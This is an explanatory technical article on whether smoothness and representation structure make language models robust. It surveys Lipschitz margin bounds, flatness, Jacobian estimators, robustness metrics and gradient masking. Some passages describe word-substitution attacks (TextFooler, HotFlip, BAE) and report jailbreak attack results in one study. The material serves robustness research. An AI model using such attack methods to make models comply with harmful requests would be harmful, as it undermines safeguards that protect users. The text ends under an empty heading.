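# Does a smoother, better-structured representation space make language models more robust?

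## What smoothness, structure and robustness mean in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for each possible output, such as the next word of a reply or a label for a review. It first turns the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and then computes the scores from those vectors. People mistype and rephrase, a few deliberately search for wording that makes the model fail, and many enter text of a kind that was rare in the training data. A model is robust to the extent that its outputs stay correct despite this variation. Many researchers suspect that robustness depends largely on the geometry of the vectors, and that a model should be more robust if its vectors change gradually with the input or lie in a well-ordered arrangement.

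A short and correct proof stands behind part of that idea, but it covers less ground than people tend to assume.

### From a sentence to an answer

A language model can be used to label a review such as "The film was funny" as positive or negative. A tokeniser splits this review into four tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a common size, the four together make a single point x with 16,384 coordinates.

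The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using an operation called attention to mix in information from other positions. A layer's output vectors are its representations. A final matrix computes one score per label from the last layer's representation. If "positive" gets 3 and "negative" gets 1, a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88% and 12%, and the model outputs "positive", the label with the higher score. A chat model goes through the same steps for each token of its reply, except that it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.

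The numbers inside the layers are the weights. Developers first set them by pretraining the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples of one task, such as labelled film reviews. An algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Many smoothing methods add a term to that loss, which is a form of regularisation.

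*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2025) defines smoothness using token embeddings in place of the tokens themselves, because a model's layers can process a point halfway between the embeddings of "funny" and "amusing", but no text lies halfway between the two words. The definitions below also use embeddings.

### Smoothness

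Write f for the map from the embeddings x to some output, either a representation or the scores. The usual way to express that f is smooth is the inequality

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′,

where the bars mean length. The smallest L that satisfies it is the Lipschitz constant. With L = 4, moving the embeddings by 0.1 cannot move the output by more than 0.4.

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of first derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, so each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes with one input coordinate. For the two scores of the film review, it has 2 rows and 16,384 columns. After a small step δ, the output is approximately f(x) + J(x)δ. The spectral norm, ‖J(x)‖₂, is the largest factor by which J(x) can stretch a step, and it measures sensitivity only at x. The Lipschitz constant L bounds sensitivity at every point, so the largest norm measured across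 a thousand reviews gives only a lower bound on L. Measuring a thousand more might raise that bound.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, one for each output number, and its norm measures how fast the sensitivity itself changes. The function sin(100x)/100 shows why anyone would want it. Its slope never exceeds 1, so L = 1, but the slope swings from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.03, and a derivative taken at one point is a poor guide to the neighbourhood. (Papers on optimisation often call a function "L-smooth" when its gradient satisfies the inequality, which is a condition on the Hessian. Here smoothness means the plain inequality unless the Hessian comes up by name.)

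A model that gives every review the same scores is perfectly smooth (L = 0) but useless. The effect of a smoothness constraint also depends on where it applies. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of smoothing a small classifier. Holding every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 over the entire input space badly damaged accuracy, while penalising large gradients only around the training data did not.

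### The margin argument

How far an input can move before the answer changes depends on both smoothness and the margin m, which is the score of the chosen answer minus the highest score among the other answers. For the film review, m = 3 − 1 = 2. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved how smoothness and margin combine in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

Suppose that the scores have Lipschitz constant L, and move the embeddings by a step δ. Let a be the resulting change in the positive score and b the change in the negative one. The inequality gives a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Within that limit the margin shrinks most when the two scores share the change equally, the positive score falling by L‖δ‖/√2 and the negative score rising by as much. The margin then loses √2·L‖δ‖. The label can flip only if this loss uses up the whole of m, so the answer cannot change as long as

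‖δ‖ < m/(√2·L).

With m = 2 and L = 4, the safe distance is 2/(4√2), or about 0.35. At that distance, the worst possible step lowers the positive score from 3 to 2 and raises the negative score from 1 to 2, producing a tie. Adding more labels does not change the result, because the highest rival score cannot rise by more than the largest rise in any single rival score.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the current general form, which allows other measures of distance. They note that it guarantees only that the answer is stable inside the radius, not that it is correct. If the model had labelled "The film was funny" negative with a margin of 2, it would have stayed wrong for 0.35 in every direction. They also point out that a large margin doesn't guarantee stability unless L is known. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 20, but it also raises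 L to 40, so the radius is still 0.35.

In practice, computing L exactly is intractable for networks of any size, and multiplying the constants of the separate layers is easier but overestimates it. In an ordinarily trained image classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee a median radius of 0.012, while the attack they ran needed a median step of 0.97 to change the label. They estimated that the overestimate of L accounted for a factor of about 40 of that gap. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, standard attention multiplies the input by itself. Its derivatives therefore grow without limit as the input grows, so no finite L holds over the whole space. A proof for a transformer can only cover a bounded region, such as one that contains the embeddings of all real tokens.

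### The shape of the space and the flatness of the loss

Smoothness in this sense is a local property, concerning a text and its neighbours. Researchers also study global structure, which is how the representations of many thousands of texts lie relative to one another. They ask whether the representations vary equally in all directions (isotropy), how many dimensions they fill, and whether, for example, positive and negative reviews form separate clusters.

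Improving a representation space's structure can make the map into it less smooth. Suppose representations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Dividing each direction by its standard deviation makes the space isotropic, but it also magnifies every small change along the narrow direction a hundredfold. Smoothness can also change while structure stays the same. Halving all the representations halves the Jacobian, which makes the map smoother, but leaves the shape of the space unchanged. *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports better resistance to attacks after removing principal components (directions of greatest variance). This is evidence about structure, but because structure and smoothness can change separately, it does not show that a smoother map was responsible.

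Flatness is different again, because it concerns the weights. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights, with the inputs held fixed, barely raise the loss. Foret and colleagues introduced a training method that looks for such minima in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). It solves

min over w of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of Loss(w + Δ) ],

which means finding weights w whose whole neighbourhood of radius ρ has a low loss. Bahri and colleagues carried the method over to language models in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021), with accuracy on new data as the goal. The perturbation Δ never touches the input.

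There is a real link between flatness and smoothness all the same. A network's first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁, so a small change in x has much the same effect as some small change in W₁. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound:

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖)·‖∇_W₁ f‖.

A flat minimum therefore limits how sensitive the model is to its input, if the first-layer weights are not too large, the inputs are not too small, and the model fits its training data exactly. The limit applies at the training points and, with further assumptions, close to them.

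Flatness can be misleading beyond those points. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for sharpness at the last layer that contains the factor Σp(1−p), summed over the label probabilities p. For the film review, this factor is 0.21 when the model gives one label a probability of 88%, and 0.02 when it gives either label 99%. A model is therefore flat where it is confident, whether or not its prediction is correct. In the paper's image experiments, attacks tended to move pictures out of sharp regions and into broad flat ones, where the classifier was confident but wrong.

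Walter and colleagues also derived a guaranteed safe radius from flatness, but the derivation has an error. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that it treats the slope of the loss at each example as zero because the average loss is at its minimum. Slopes can cancel in the average without any of them being zero. In a counterexample with three training points, the true rise in loss was more than 210 times the formula's upper bound.

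Little evidence links flatness to robustness in language models. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues compared fifty copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies' error rates on one set of unfamiliar test sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness (the opposite of flatness) and error never exceeded 0.04.

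### Three kinds of robustness

The word "robustness" hides at least as many differences as "smoothness" does. The film review can change in three quite different ways:

- Somebody types "The film was fnuny" or writes "amusing" instead. These are random or natural small changes, and nobody chose them to cause trouble.
- A program tries one substitution after another until the label flips. The result is a worst-case change.
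- A shop gives the model its grocery reviews, among them "The milk tasted funny". This is distribution shift, and here there was never an original sentence for anyone to alter.

Papers categorize robustness differently. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists adversarial inputs, distribution shifts and subtle prompt variations separately, but *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) groups noisy prompts with deliberate manipulation under "adversarial robustness". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) scores resistance to the worst available attack separately from output stability under small changes. The meaning of a reported gain in "adversarial robustness" therefore depends on which changes the test included.

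The margin argument fits worst-case changes best, but even there it needs four premises. The model must label the original text correctly, with some margin. The constant L must hold everywhere within the radius, which a measurement at x cannot establish. Every substitution available to the attacker must fall within the radius. And the substitution must not change the correct label. This last premise fails more often than one might expect. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites work in which a significant portion of supposedly harmless edits changed the correct label or left human raters in disagreement. For example, adding two letters turns "funny" into "unfunny", and a model smooth enough to ignore the difference would mislabel one of them.

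Robustness to random noise is a much weaker requirement than robustness to worst-case changes, because only the model's average sensitivity has to be low. A random step of length d changes the two scores by roughly d·‖J‖_F/√16,384, where J is again their Jacobian and ‖J‖_F, its Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A step of the same length in the worst direction changes them by d·‖J‖₂. Since J has only two rows, ‖J‖_F is at most √2·‖J‖₂, so the worst step changes the scores at least 90 times as much as a typical random one. This is why, as Brau and colleagues remark, adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. Typos and synonyms fall somewhere in between because they don't move the embeddings in random directions. Robustness to them requires the model to respond weakly along the directions in which people's wording actually varies.

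The argument doesn't apply to distribution shift, because there is no clean x to measure a distance from. A different theorem can partly replace it. The Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average distance the inputs of domain P must be moved to turn them into those of domain Q. Rosca and colleagues recall a duality result which implies that, if the loss as a function of the input has Lipschitz constant K, the average loss in the two domains differs by at most K·W₁(P, Q). With K = 4 and W₁(P, Q) = 5, the bound allows the average loss to rise by 20, whereas guessing between two labels by coin toss gives a loss of only 0.69. The bound is informative only for domains that are close together. It also requires the correct label to change slowly from one domain to the other, but "The film was funny" and "The milk tasted funny" differ by two words and have opposite labels.

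Robustness to one kind of input change is weak evidence of robustness to another. Wang, Wang and Yang note that in computer vision, robustness to artificial perturbations brought little or no benefit under natural distribution shift. They found little work on whether the same is true for language.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were penalising the Jacobian before they worried about attacks. In 1991 Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published "double backpropagation", which adds to the loss a penalty on its derivatives with respect to the input, to improve accuracy on new data. Interest in these penalties revived in computer vision after 2013, when researchers found that invisible changes to a picture could change the label a model gave it. The full Jacobian took a lot of computation, so several groups penalised each layer separately instead.

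Hoffman and colleagues made the full penalty quick to compute in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019). On handwritten digits, the penalty cut the norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1, and clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. On small colour photographs, the norm fell from 115 to 4 and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. They tested random noise, attacks and a new domain separately. The digit models were clearly more robust to noise and attacks, but they called their evidence on the new domain, a different collection of digits, preliminary.

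Language researchers have trained models on slightly perturbed embeddings since 2017. Direct penalties on derivatives came later. Jukić and Šnajder's method, JacHess, penalises both the Jacobian and the Hessian at a model's intermediate layers, and when they published it they wrote that nobody had yet used such penalties on language. They tested it on models of up to seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

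## How smoothness and robustness are measured

A training method that penalises the Jacobian has to measure it first, and a language model's Jacobian is too large to write out. For the four-token sentence "The film was funny", the input and one layer's output each have 16,384 coordinates, so the Jacobian contains 268 million derivatives. Researchers therefore estimate its norm without computing the full matrix, or use an indicator of smoothness that takes less computation. Robustness can be measured by counting wrong answers, but the usual scores often disagree about which of two models is more robust.

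### The norm of the Jacobian

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives in a neural network, delivers one row of J per pass. For the same cost it can deliver any weighted sum of the rows, and Hutchinson's estimator needs only a few such sums. Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, describes the version that JacHess uses. Draw a vector v of independent random numbers, one per output, with mean 0 and variance 1. Compute vᵀJ in a single pass and square its length. On average this gives the squared Frobenius norm:

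E‖vᵀJ‖² = ‖J‖_F².

Suppose the Jacobian is J = [[1,2],[0,1]] and v contains only 1s and −1s. The projection (1,1) adds the two rows, giving (1,3), whose squared length is 10. The projection (1,−1) subtracts the second row from the first, giving (1,1), whose squared length is 2. The mean is 6, which equals the sum of the squared entries, 1 + 4 + 0 + 1. The rows aren't orthogonal, so the first projection overestimates this sum by 4 and the second underestimates it by 4. Because a single projection can be far off, an estimate needs several projections or an average over many texts.

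The same method works for the Hessian, one output number at a time. A layer has thousands of these numbers, so JacHess samples a few.

The Frobenius norm here is √6, or 2.45. The spectral norm, the largest stretch in any direction, is 2.41. A different procedure, power iteration, finds it by starting from any step, such as (0,1). J turns this step into (2,1), and Jᵀ turns that into (2,5), a direction that J stretches more. Applying J again gives (12,5), which increases the length from 5.39 to 13. That is a factor of 2.414, which already matches the exact value to three decimals.

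The two norms are close in this example because one direction dominates. In a matrix of rank r, the Frobenius norm can be up to √r times the spectral norm. Suppose one layer stretches each of 4,096 directions by 0.1, and another stretches one direction by 5 and maps the rest to zero. The second layer looks smoother by the Frobenius norm, which is 5 compared with 6.4 for the first. But an attacker looks for the step that changes the output most, and a step of the same size can change the second layer's output fifty times as much.

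Jukić argues that the Frobenius norm can stand in for the spectral norm because it is never smaller, so pushing it low enough must lower the spectral norm too. This is guaranteed only once the Frobenius norm falls below the spectral norm's starting value. In the first imaginary layer, it would have to fall from 6.4 to below 0.1.

### Smoothness over longer steps

A derivative describes an infinitesimal step, but replacing a word moves the embeddings a finite distance. An empirical Lipschitz ratio, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖/‖x − x′‖, covers the whole step between the embeddings x and x′ of two real texts. If changing "funny" to "amusing" moves the embeddings by 1.2 and the last layer's representation by 3, the ratio is 2.5. The largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

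Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combine a derivative with a finite distance. For two prompts with the same meaning, whose representations at some layer differ by Δh, they approximate the change in the log probability of the correct answer and bound it:

|Δ log p| ≲ ‖∇ log p‖·‖Δh‖.

Liu and Chu found that the right-hand side correlates strongly with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how much a model's results depend on wording. But the approximation is good only for small Δh, and in a Llama model with three billion weights, ‖Δh‖ grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. They contrast this growth with an image classifier, where the vectors for pictures of the same class moved closer together. However, they had first scaled each picture's vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that they did not scale the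 text vectors this way, so some of the contrast may come from the text vectors being longer.

The Besov index, which Jukić uses to decide when to stop training, measures how simple a pattern the labels form across a layer's representations. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, so Jukić follows an approximation by Elisha and Dekel. It begins with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that learns to predict the labels from the representations. Each split in a tree corrects the prediction a little, and each correction counts as one "wavelet". Keep only the m largest corrections and record the remaining error σ_m. This error falls roughly as

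σ_m ≈ c·m^(−α),

and α is the index. With α = 0.5, four times as many corrections halve the error, and with α = 1 they quarter it. A high α means that a few coarse cuts separate most of the labels.

This procedure never changes the text, so a model could have a high Besov index on clean reviews and still place the misspelled "The film was fnuny" on the wrong side of the space. The index is closer to a measure of structure than of Lipschitz smoothness, although the literature calls both "smoothness".

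*SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each text by how much its distances to neighbouring texts change between a model's first and last layers. It represents each text as one vector at each of these two layers, then builds a graph for each layer that links nearby texts. The distance between two texts is the electrical resistance there would be between them if every link were a resistor, so texts joined by many short routes count as close. For each neighbour, γ is the distance at the last layer divided by the distance at the first, and the text's score is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours. This sum has its minimum of 2 when the distance stays the same, and it is 8.125 when the distance either doubles or halves.

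A text therefore counts as equally fragile whether the model moves its neighbours away from it or closer to it. Treating movement closer as fragility is odd from the Lipschitz point of view. Most people would call a model robust if it mapped "The film was funny" and "The movie was amusing" to nearly the same point.

To test the score, Cheng and colleagues edited the 1% of texts with the lowest scores (supposedly robust) and the 1% with the highest (supposedly fragile), then compared the output vectors before and after. With the language model GPT-2 and film reviews, the average cosine similarity was 0.998 for the robust group and 0.977 for the fragile group. Ranking the texts by Jacobian instead gave a difference of only 0.0001, in the wrong direction. However, similarity between output vectors is itself a kind of smoothness, and it doesn't show whether any answer changed. They also ran jailbreak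 attacks, which search for wording that gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request. These succeeded more often on the top-scoring 1% of requests than on a random 1%, but each group contained only about five of the dataset's 520 requests.

### A stability bound for the next token

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, look only at the final step, from the last representation h to the probabilities of the next token. Their Token Constraint Bound is

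δ = ε/‖J‖_F,

where J holds the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to h, and ε is the change in the probabilities that one is willing to tolerate. It needs no random projections, because the norm has an exact formula:

‖J‖_F² = Σ pᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖².

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is that token's row in the final matrix, and μ is the average of the rows weighted by probability.

For the two-label film review, this reduces to ‖J‖_F = √2·p(1−p)·D, where p is the model's probability for "positive" and D is the distance between the two labels' rows. With D = 1, the bound is about 6.7ε when p is 88% and about 71ε when p is 99%. The factor p(1−p) makes confident predictions look flat, and here also stable, whether or not they are right.

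With a full vocabulary, the bound can also be large for the opposite reason. If the probability is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, each pᵢ² is a millionth and the sum is small. Liu and colleagues measured this on 309 varied prompts. The bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability, and of −0.40 with the margin between the top two tokens. So on these prompts, a high bound tended to go with a small margin, where a small disturbance can most easily change the top token. The bound rose with the margin only on 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, with a correlation of 0.62.

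They also found answers that were stable and wrong. Llama-3.1-8B solved one arithmetic word problem correctly with a bound of 8.2. After they added the clarification "7 days" to the question, the model answered incorrectly with a bound of 47. Another version of the prompt produced a wrong answer with a bound of 49,450.

The best evidence for the bound comes from using it to choose prompts. Prompts that Liu and colleagues tuned for both accuracy and a high bound had a worst-case accuracy of 65% under small changes, compared with 40% for prompts tuned for the probability of the right answer. Ordinary accuracy was nearly the same (72% and 70%).

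### Comparing clean and altered inputs

To see where in a network a typo takes effect, researchers compare a layer's representations of the clean text with its representations of the altered text. The most common tool is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the clean tokens' representations in the rows of a matrix A and the altered ones in B, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖_F² / (‖AᵀA‖_F·‖BᵀB‖_F).

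CKA lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 if the tokens keep the same arrangement relative to one another. If each representation were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers.

Rotating all the representations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses CKA for this reason to compare models trained on clean data with models trained on noisy data. Training might only rotate the space, which would lower the cosine similarity between matching vectors without changing their arrangement.

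Ignoring rotation makes sense when CKA compares two models, but less so when it compares one model's representations of two inputs, because the model's final matrix does not rotate with them. Flipping the sign of every representation leaves CKA at 1 but changes the film review's scores from 3 and 1 to −3 and −1, so its label becomes "negative".

CKA also depends heavily on outlier dimensions, the few coordinates with far larger variance than the rest. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and stays the same, while a hundred others have a standard deviation of 1 and are replaced with new noise. With enough tokens, CKA is still about 0.99, but it falls close to 0 if the large coordinate is removed. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore removed the five coordinates with the highest variance before comparing clean and altered text in GPT-2.

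Chan and colleagues could not easily remove the effect of retokenisation. "Funny" may be one token while "fnuny" splits into three, which moves every later token two places to the right. They cut all texts to 128 tokens, so the matrices are the same size, but row 50 of one may still not correspond to row 50 of the other. Typos and random characters gave the lowest CKA values in their study, and an unknown part of that drop is due to misalignment. Only two of their six kinds of change, replacing tokens and shuffling them, keep the number of tokens fixed.

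The second tool, two-nearest-neighbour intrinsic dimension, does not need matching rows. For each representation, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and take the ratio r₂/r₁. In a space of many dimensions, volume grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first, so the ratios are close to 1. The estimate for N points is

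d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

Three points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 give d = 3/0.54, or about 5.6. A study of altered text reports how much d changes. This is a weak comparison, since two sets of representations can have the same dimension and nothing else in common. Retokenisation also affects it, because the altered text contributes different tokens. (Isotropy scores and effective rank summarise the shape of the whole space instead.)

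Which change appears most damaging often depends on the measure. When Chan and colleagues altered 30% of each text, random characters changed GPT-2's continuation the most. The edit distance from the original continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for random characters and 0.58 for random tokens. But the model's loss was higher for random tokens (8.6) than for random characters (7.2), partly because random tokens are hard for any model to predict.

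### Scoring robustness

Most robustness scores start from a word-substitution attack. TextFooler, a common one, deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. It then tries replacing the most influential words with similar ones until the model's prediction changes or the candidates run out. Accuracy after attack is the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts that the model mislabels after the attack. Other papers report the drop from clean accuracy, either in percentage points or as a percentage of clean accuracy.

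Measuring prompt sensitivity doesn't require an attacker. One version of the score takes several phrasings of each question and averages the difference in result over all pairs of phrasings. With 12 phrasings, there are 66 pairs. If 9 phrasings lead to the right answer and 3 to a wrong one, the results differ in 27 pairs, so the question scores 27/66, or about 0.41.

The following numbers are invented, but there is nothing unusual about them.

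| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% | (not a robustness score) |
| Accuracy after attack | 50% | 46% | A |
| Drop from clean accuracy | 45 points | 34 points | B |
| Attack success rate | 47.4% | 42.5% | B |
| Prompt-sensitivity score | 0.05 | 0.12 | A |

The accuracy drop and the attack success rate can also rank models differently. If an attack cuts one model's accuracy from 90% to 60% and another's from 60% to 36%, the first model loses more points (30 versus 24), but the attack flips a larger share of the second model's correct answers (two fifths versus one third). A model that labels every review positive has a drop, a success rate and a prompt sensitivity of zero, so none of these scores can be interpreted without clean accuracy.

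All the attack scores count a text as a failure if the search finds one variant that the model mislabels. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimates how common such variants are. A review with 20 replaceable words and four alternatives for each has 95 trillion variants, so the paper uses random samples. About 1,060 variants are enough to estimate the share the model labels correctly to within five percentage points, with 99% confidence. An attack made BERT mislabel more than 89% of long film reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for over 90% of the reviews, BERT correctly labelled more than 90% of the variants made by random substitution. BERT is quite robust by this second measure, which is closer to what an ordinary user would experience.

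### How the scores mislead

The simplest way to improve a smoothness measure without improving the model is to halve all of the model's scores. The Jacobian and the margin both halve, so the safe distance stays the same, and the model gives the same answer on every input. A paper that reports only a smaller Jacobian has not ruled this out. The problem is harder to spot inside the network, because one layer can halve its output, and therefore its Jacobian, while the next layer doubles its weights and keeps the model's overall function the same.

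Measures based on probabilities err in the opposite direction. Multiplying the film review's scores by ten raises the probability of "positive" to 99.9999998%. The derivatives of the probabilities then fall almost to zero, so the Token Constraint Bound becomes very large.

An attack such as TextFooler also works less well here, because it looks for words whose removal lowers the probability, and no removal visibly does. Researchers call this gradient masking. The variants that the model misclassifies still exist, but the attack no longer has the signal it uses to find them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on a film-review classifier with a clean accuracy of 89%. TextFooler cut its accuracy to 17.8%. Rescaling the scores to make the model extremely confident raised the accuracy under the same attack to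 54.4%, although the rescaling did not change any predicted labels.

The remedy is to calibrate the model by dividing its scores by a constant, chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out texts. The attacker searches for variants that fool the calibrated copy, then tries them on the original. Under this attack, accuracy returned to 17.8%. Raina and colleagues also found the effect in models that nobody had rescaled on purpose. One defence borrowed from computer vision normalises gradients during training, which also makes the model extremely confident. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5% before calibration and 18.4% after.

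Rescaling can therefore create a false link between smoothness and robustness. If a study measured smoothness on the probabilities and robustness with an uncalibrated attack, both measures could improve even though the model's answers had not changed.

A model can also look more robust because it scored higher to begin with. Jukić replaced between 5% and 20% of the tokens in the texts of an eight-task benchmark with an "unknown" marker. At 20%, Llama-2-7B scored 0.829 with JacHess and 0.786 with ordinary fine-tuning, a lead of 4.3 points. But the lead was already 3.1 points at 5%, so most of it had little to do with the heavier corruption. With OPT-6.7B, the lead grew only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. The BERT result is more convincing evidence of robustness, because JacHess's lead grew from 2.3 to 5.8 points as its score fell only half as fast as with ordinary fine-tuning.

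Finally, attacks differ in strength. The classifier that kept 17.8% accuracy under TextFooler kept 31.4% under BAE, another word-substitution attack. Strength also depends on how many replacements an attack tries. Chan and colleagues used HotFlip, which shortlists replacement tokens by gradient and then tries them. Lengthening the shortlist from 1 candidate to 100 raised GPT-2's loss from 8.9 to 11.7. Studies also set different limits on the number of queries and on how similar a replacement must be to the original word. A loose similarity limit makes every model look fragile, partly because it allows edits that change the correct label. Accuracies after attack can therefore seldom be compared meaningfully between papers.

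### What a fair test holds fixed

To test whether smoothing makes a model more robust, one would train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same data for the same number of steps, with several random seeds each, and vary only the smoothing. The smoothness measure should not change when the model's scores are rescaled. A reasonable choice is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient with respect to the embeddings, which approximates the distance to the nearest change of label. Halving the scores halves both the margin and the gradient norm, so their ratio stays the same.

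Both copies need calibrating before the attack. The attack must then run a separate search against each copy, because variants that fool one may not fool the other. Both searches must use the same query limit, replacement list and similarity threshold. Scoring only the texts that both copies label correctly before the attack alters them removes the advantage that a better classifier would have.

Random edits at the same positions make a useful control. When Chan and colleagues ran HotFlip on 30% of GPT-2's tokens, the loss was 11.0, compared with 8.5 for random tokens in the same positions, so the number of edits could not explain the difference. The smoothing also needs a control, which can be a third copy of the model trained with another form of regularisation that raises clean accuracy by the same amount. If that copy resists the attack as well as the smoothed one, the gain probably did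 not come from smoothness.

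## How a changed word becomes a change in embedding space

The inequality that defines smoothness covers every step from the embeddings x, however short, but most of those steps don't correspond to any edit of the text. The embedding table holds one vector per token, so editing a text can only replace one of these vectors with another, and the length of that step depends on the two tokens. Many smoothing methods train a model on far shorter steps than any such replacement produces, so whether that training helps against changed words is an empirical question.

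### No radius fits

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a miniature version of BERT. It measures the distance between two embeddings as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest two tokens in the 30,522-token vocabulary are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper's perturbations have a radius of only 0.001 to 0.002, which is too small to reach from one token to another. The paper states that it addresses continuous perturbations, not word substitutions.

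A larger ball has the opposite problem. Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, with these invented values:

| Token | Embedding | Distance from "funny" |
|---|---|---|
| funny | (2.0, 1.0) | 0 |
| boring | (2.0, 1.9) | 0.9 |
| sunny | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| amusing | (3.2, 1.0) | 1.2 |

In embedding space, a ball of radius 0.1 around "funny" contains no other token. A ball large enough to include "amusing" also includes "boring" and "sunny", so a model trained to output "positive" for every point in that ball would label "The film was boring" positive.

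The margin argument leads to the same conflict. With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 4, the safe distance for "The film was funny" was 0.35. To guarantee the label over a jump of 1.2, the constant would have to fall below 2/(1.2·√2), or about 1.18. But that guarantee would also cover the shorter jump to "boring", so the model would have to give both reviews the same label. Replacing several words lowers the permitted constant further. Four jumps of 1.2 at different positions add up to a step of 1.2·√4 = 2.4, which halves it.

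Choosing a radius is no easier in real embedding tables, which have thousands of dimensions. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) found about 150 tokens at the same distance from a typical token in Mistral-7B, so a ball around that token contains either all of them or none. The right radius may also differ from token to token. If tokens lay evenly on a smooth d-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of a small ball would multiply the number of tokens inside by about 2^d, whatever the starting radius. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested this on GPT-2's table and found tokens for which the growth rate changes abruptly. For the token "φ", the change occurs at a radius of roughly 3.9.

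### Fragile between words, stable on them

Suppose the model's label flips at the point (2.0, 0.7), which is 0.3 away from "funny". An attack on the embeddings will find this point and make the model look fragile. But no token has that embedding, and the model may still label "amusing" correctly. Yang and colleagues raise this as a limitation of robustness proofs in the continuous space, since a proof can fail because of vectors that match no real word.

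Conversely, a model could give the same answer everywhere within 0.8 of "funny" and the wrong answer at "amusing". It would pass every robustness test with a radius of up to 0.8, but a word-substitution attack could succeed on its first try.

Mapping each perturbed embedding back to its nearest token shows whether the perturbation has reached another word. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* on a method that trains a model on several tasks in turn, partly on perturbed embeddings. They perturbed the input embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B with one gradient step and a radius of 0.1, then looked up the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to each perturbed vector. They recovered the original token at every position on all six tasks, which ranged from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines.

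The perturbations moved the average token by less than 0.01, while the original token led the runner-up in cosine similarity by at least 0.073 on every task. A lead of 0.073 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees between the two tokens' embeddings, so a vector would have to move by roughly a fifth of its length before the other token became the better match. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are largely imperceptible at the token level. Perturbations of this size therefore never give the model an input that resembles a different word.

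Their robustness results don't show whether the training helped against changes to real words. Adding the smoothing component raised the average score under five attacks from 37.5 to 43.2, but four of those attacks perturb embeddings, and only one changes words, using synonyms and typos. The average would be the same if the score rose by about 7 points on each embedding attack and not at all on the word attack.

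Still, training inside a ball that contains no other word's embedding can change the model's behaviour outside it. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024) trained chat models against perturbed embeddings and found that the resulting robustness can extend to text attacks.

### Matching a word change to a radius

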